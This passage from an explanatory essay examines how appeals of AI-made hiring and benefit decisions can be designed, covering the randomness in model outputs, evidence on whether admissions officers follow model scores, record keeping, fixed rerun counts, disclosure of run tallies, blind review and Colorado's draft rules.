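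Having a person review appeals instead of rerunning the model doesn't remove the problem. If the reviewer grants 40% of appeals, the two groups with a *p* of 0.5 end at 70% and 54%. Operators should therefore record who appeals as well as who wins, and measure gaps between groups in final outcomes.

### Do people simply follow the score?

Human review offers little protection if reviewers copy the model's decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested whether they do, using real decisions at a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models to predict each applicant's chance of admission, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were similarly accurate, but their scores, from 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. The average difference across all applications was 1.5 points.

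For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw, without telling them which model it came from. Where the two scores differed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score. The standard error was 0.33, so this difference could easily be due to chance. It did not grow steadily as the scores got further apart, and it did not appear among applicants with high scores.

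That is encouraging, but even a small effect could matter because the university admitted only 5.44% of applicants. Among those whose scores differed, about 4% got in when officers saw the lower score. The data can rule out only effects larger than roughly one percentage point, and one point is a quarter of that 4%. The choice of model could therefore have changed an applicant's chances by an amount the experiment couldn't detect.

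The study also can't show why the score mattered so little. The officers may have given it little weight, or relied on it but ignored modest differences. The university made unusually limited use of the score, which never admitted or eliminated anyone automatically. Its officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score as a rough guide to which files to read early.

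With an automatic cutoff of 70, a score of 69 ends Reyes's application before any recruiter opens it, so no expert can correct the score. The result may not carry over to appeals, either. The officers saw a number from 1 to 10, whereas someone reviewing Reyes's appeal might see a rejection with several fluent paragraphs of justification. The experiment didn't test how persuasive those would be.

### Keeping the records

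A useful appeal begins with what the operator saved at the time of the decision. This should include:

- the file exactly as the model received it, after any conversion or extraction of facts
- the instructions, settings, seed (if there was one) and reported model version
- the full output, including the stated reasons and any score
- the final outcome, and the name of anyone who approved or changed it
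- every other run of the same file, including failed ones

The last item shows whether someone ran the file three times and kept the answer they liked. Good records would also have helped CK by showing which calculation produced the profile that lost her the contract.

The Colorado General Assembly requires companies to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. It gives version identifiers and change logs as examples but doesn't specifically require seeds, full outputs or repeated runs. Suppliers must tell the companies that use their tools about updates likely to affect the results, which should make it easier to match a decision to a version.

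The main objection to keeping complete logs is privacy. A complete log contains thousands of résumés or medical histories, along with the model's negative comments about the people in them, and a thief could steal all of it. The operator should limit access and delete the records when the period for appeals and legal claims ends. Some records will be unavailable because certain suppliers hide the model's reasoning. A log also cannot restore a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

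### Fixing the number of runs

When Reyes appeals, the employer should run the file a set number of times, such as 21, on the model version that made the original decision, to find out how much chance affected the first result. At the earlier estimate of 4.2 cents a run, this costs 88 cents. A person should still make the new decision, because even a majority vote of many runs leaves a case with a *p* of 0.5 to chance.

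The employer has to choose the number before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could keep running Reyes's file until rejections outnumbered acceptances, then stop and present the tally as confirmation. Let *r* be the chance that this eventually works. The first run is a rejection with probability 0.42, and then the employer can stop at once. With probability 0.58 it is an acceptance, and the tally then has to move two steps the other way, which happens with probability *r*². So

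*r* = 0.42 + 0.58*r*²,

and the solution that applies here is *r* = 0.42/0.58, or 72%. With exactly 21 runs, rejections would be in the majority only about 23% of the time. An applicant who could choose when to stop would have the same kind of advantage.

Any fixed number of runs is somewhat arbitrary, and 21 is few enough that three acceptances are consistent with a *p* anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.36. More runs would narrow the range, but the exact figure matters little if a person will decide the case. A more serious problem arises if the supplier has replaced the model, because the employer can then test only the new version.

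### Disclosing all the results

Reyes should receive the full count of how many runs recommended an interview and how many recommended rejection, with the reasons from the original run and the main reasons from the others. Reporting only the runs that agree with the first decision would be worse than reporting none, because it would make a close case look certain. If 12 of the 21 runs recommended an interview, Reyes can see that the rejection was not a judgement about whether to stay in the profession.

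Employers may understandably resist disclosing detailed scores and reasons, since applicants could use them to tailor their résumés to the model and a supplier may consider the scoring method a trade secret. In Europe, the authority or court can examine such material before deciding what to release. In Colorado, the company can withhold trade secrets but must tell the person it has done so. Disclosing only a count of outcomes would reveal little about how the model works.

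A tally can also mislead applicants. Someone who sees that the model accepted them in 12 of 21 runs may conclude that the employer owed them an interview, when the model may have overlooked a missing licence in those 12 runs. The employer therefore has to explain that the count measures the system's consistency, not the applicant's merit.

Requiring companies to disclose how much their decisions vary between runs may also discourage testing, because a company that never reruns a file has no embarrassing results to disclose. A regulator that wants people to see these results would have to require both testing and disclosure.

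### A reviewer who does not know the first outcome

The person who decides the appeal should first judge the file without seeing the model's result, so that the earlier rejection can't influence the new decision. Hiding the result is hard because only rejected people appeal, so a reviewer who knows that a file is an appeal also knows what the model decided.

The employer can avoid this by mixing appeals with files that the system accepted and presenting them all in the same format. With 50 appeals and 50 accepted files, the reviewer can't tell from a file's presence in the pile whether the system rejected it. Accepted applicants should keep their interviews whatever the reviewer thinks, but reviewing their files as well lets the employer measure how often the reviewer disagrees with the model in both directions. At ten minutes a file, the extra 50 files take about eight hours.

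Reyes's own letter can also reveal the outcome to the reviewer, for example if it begins "You said I was too senior". To prevent this, a second employee can add the letter's factual corrections to the file beforehand and hold back its arguments about the decision. The reviewer writes down a provisional judgement, then reads the arguments, the model's output and the tally, and explains any change of mind. This order also fits Colorado's requirement that the reviewer have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output.

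According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft of Colorado's rules called for an independent reviewer where feasible and did not allow an automated tool to assist the review. Showing the reviewer the tally from 21 new runs might count as assistance. If the final rules keep the ban on automated assistance, the employer can send the tally to Reyes and leave it out of the reviewer's folder.

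The evidence that hiding the outcome helps is indirect, because the score that the admissions officers saw barely affected them. Reviewers can also introduce disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an earlier study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges replaced the recommended terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Reviewers also disagree with one another, and having a second person review a sample of cases would show how often.

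### Reviewing close cases without an appeal

None of this helps people who never appeal. To reach them, the operator can look for close cases among all its rejections before it sends the letters. One way is to run every rejected file three more times and give it to a reviewer if any of those runs ends in acceptance. This would catch Reyes's rejection 93% of the time.

The system at first rejects about 500 of the 1,000 applicants, so this check takes 1,500 extra runs and costs about $63. It sends about 130 files to a person for review, which takes 22 hours. Using only one extra run per rejection would reduce this to $21, 71 files and 12 hours, but the check would miss Reyes 42% of the time.

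Because the check doesn't depend on who complains, it largely removes the gap between groups that arises in close cases when some groups appeal more than others. It doesn't help people the system consistently rejects because of a bias or a misread fact, so they still need a way to appeal. It also reviews only rejected files, so people accepted by luck stay accepted. If it reverses a rejection, an employer with ten interviews to offer may have to withdraw one or add an eleventh.

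Reviewing a case before the decision also delays the decision. A job applicant can usually wait a few days for an answer, but someone who depends on a disability payment may not be able to. According to MultiState, Colorado's August draft would have had companies pause the unfavourable outcome during a review where possible. Pausing the loss of a benefit the claimant already receives would mean that the agency keeps paying until the reviewer decides. The agency would lose some money on claims that turn out to be invalid, and claimants would have a reason to appeal even when they expected to lose.
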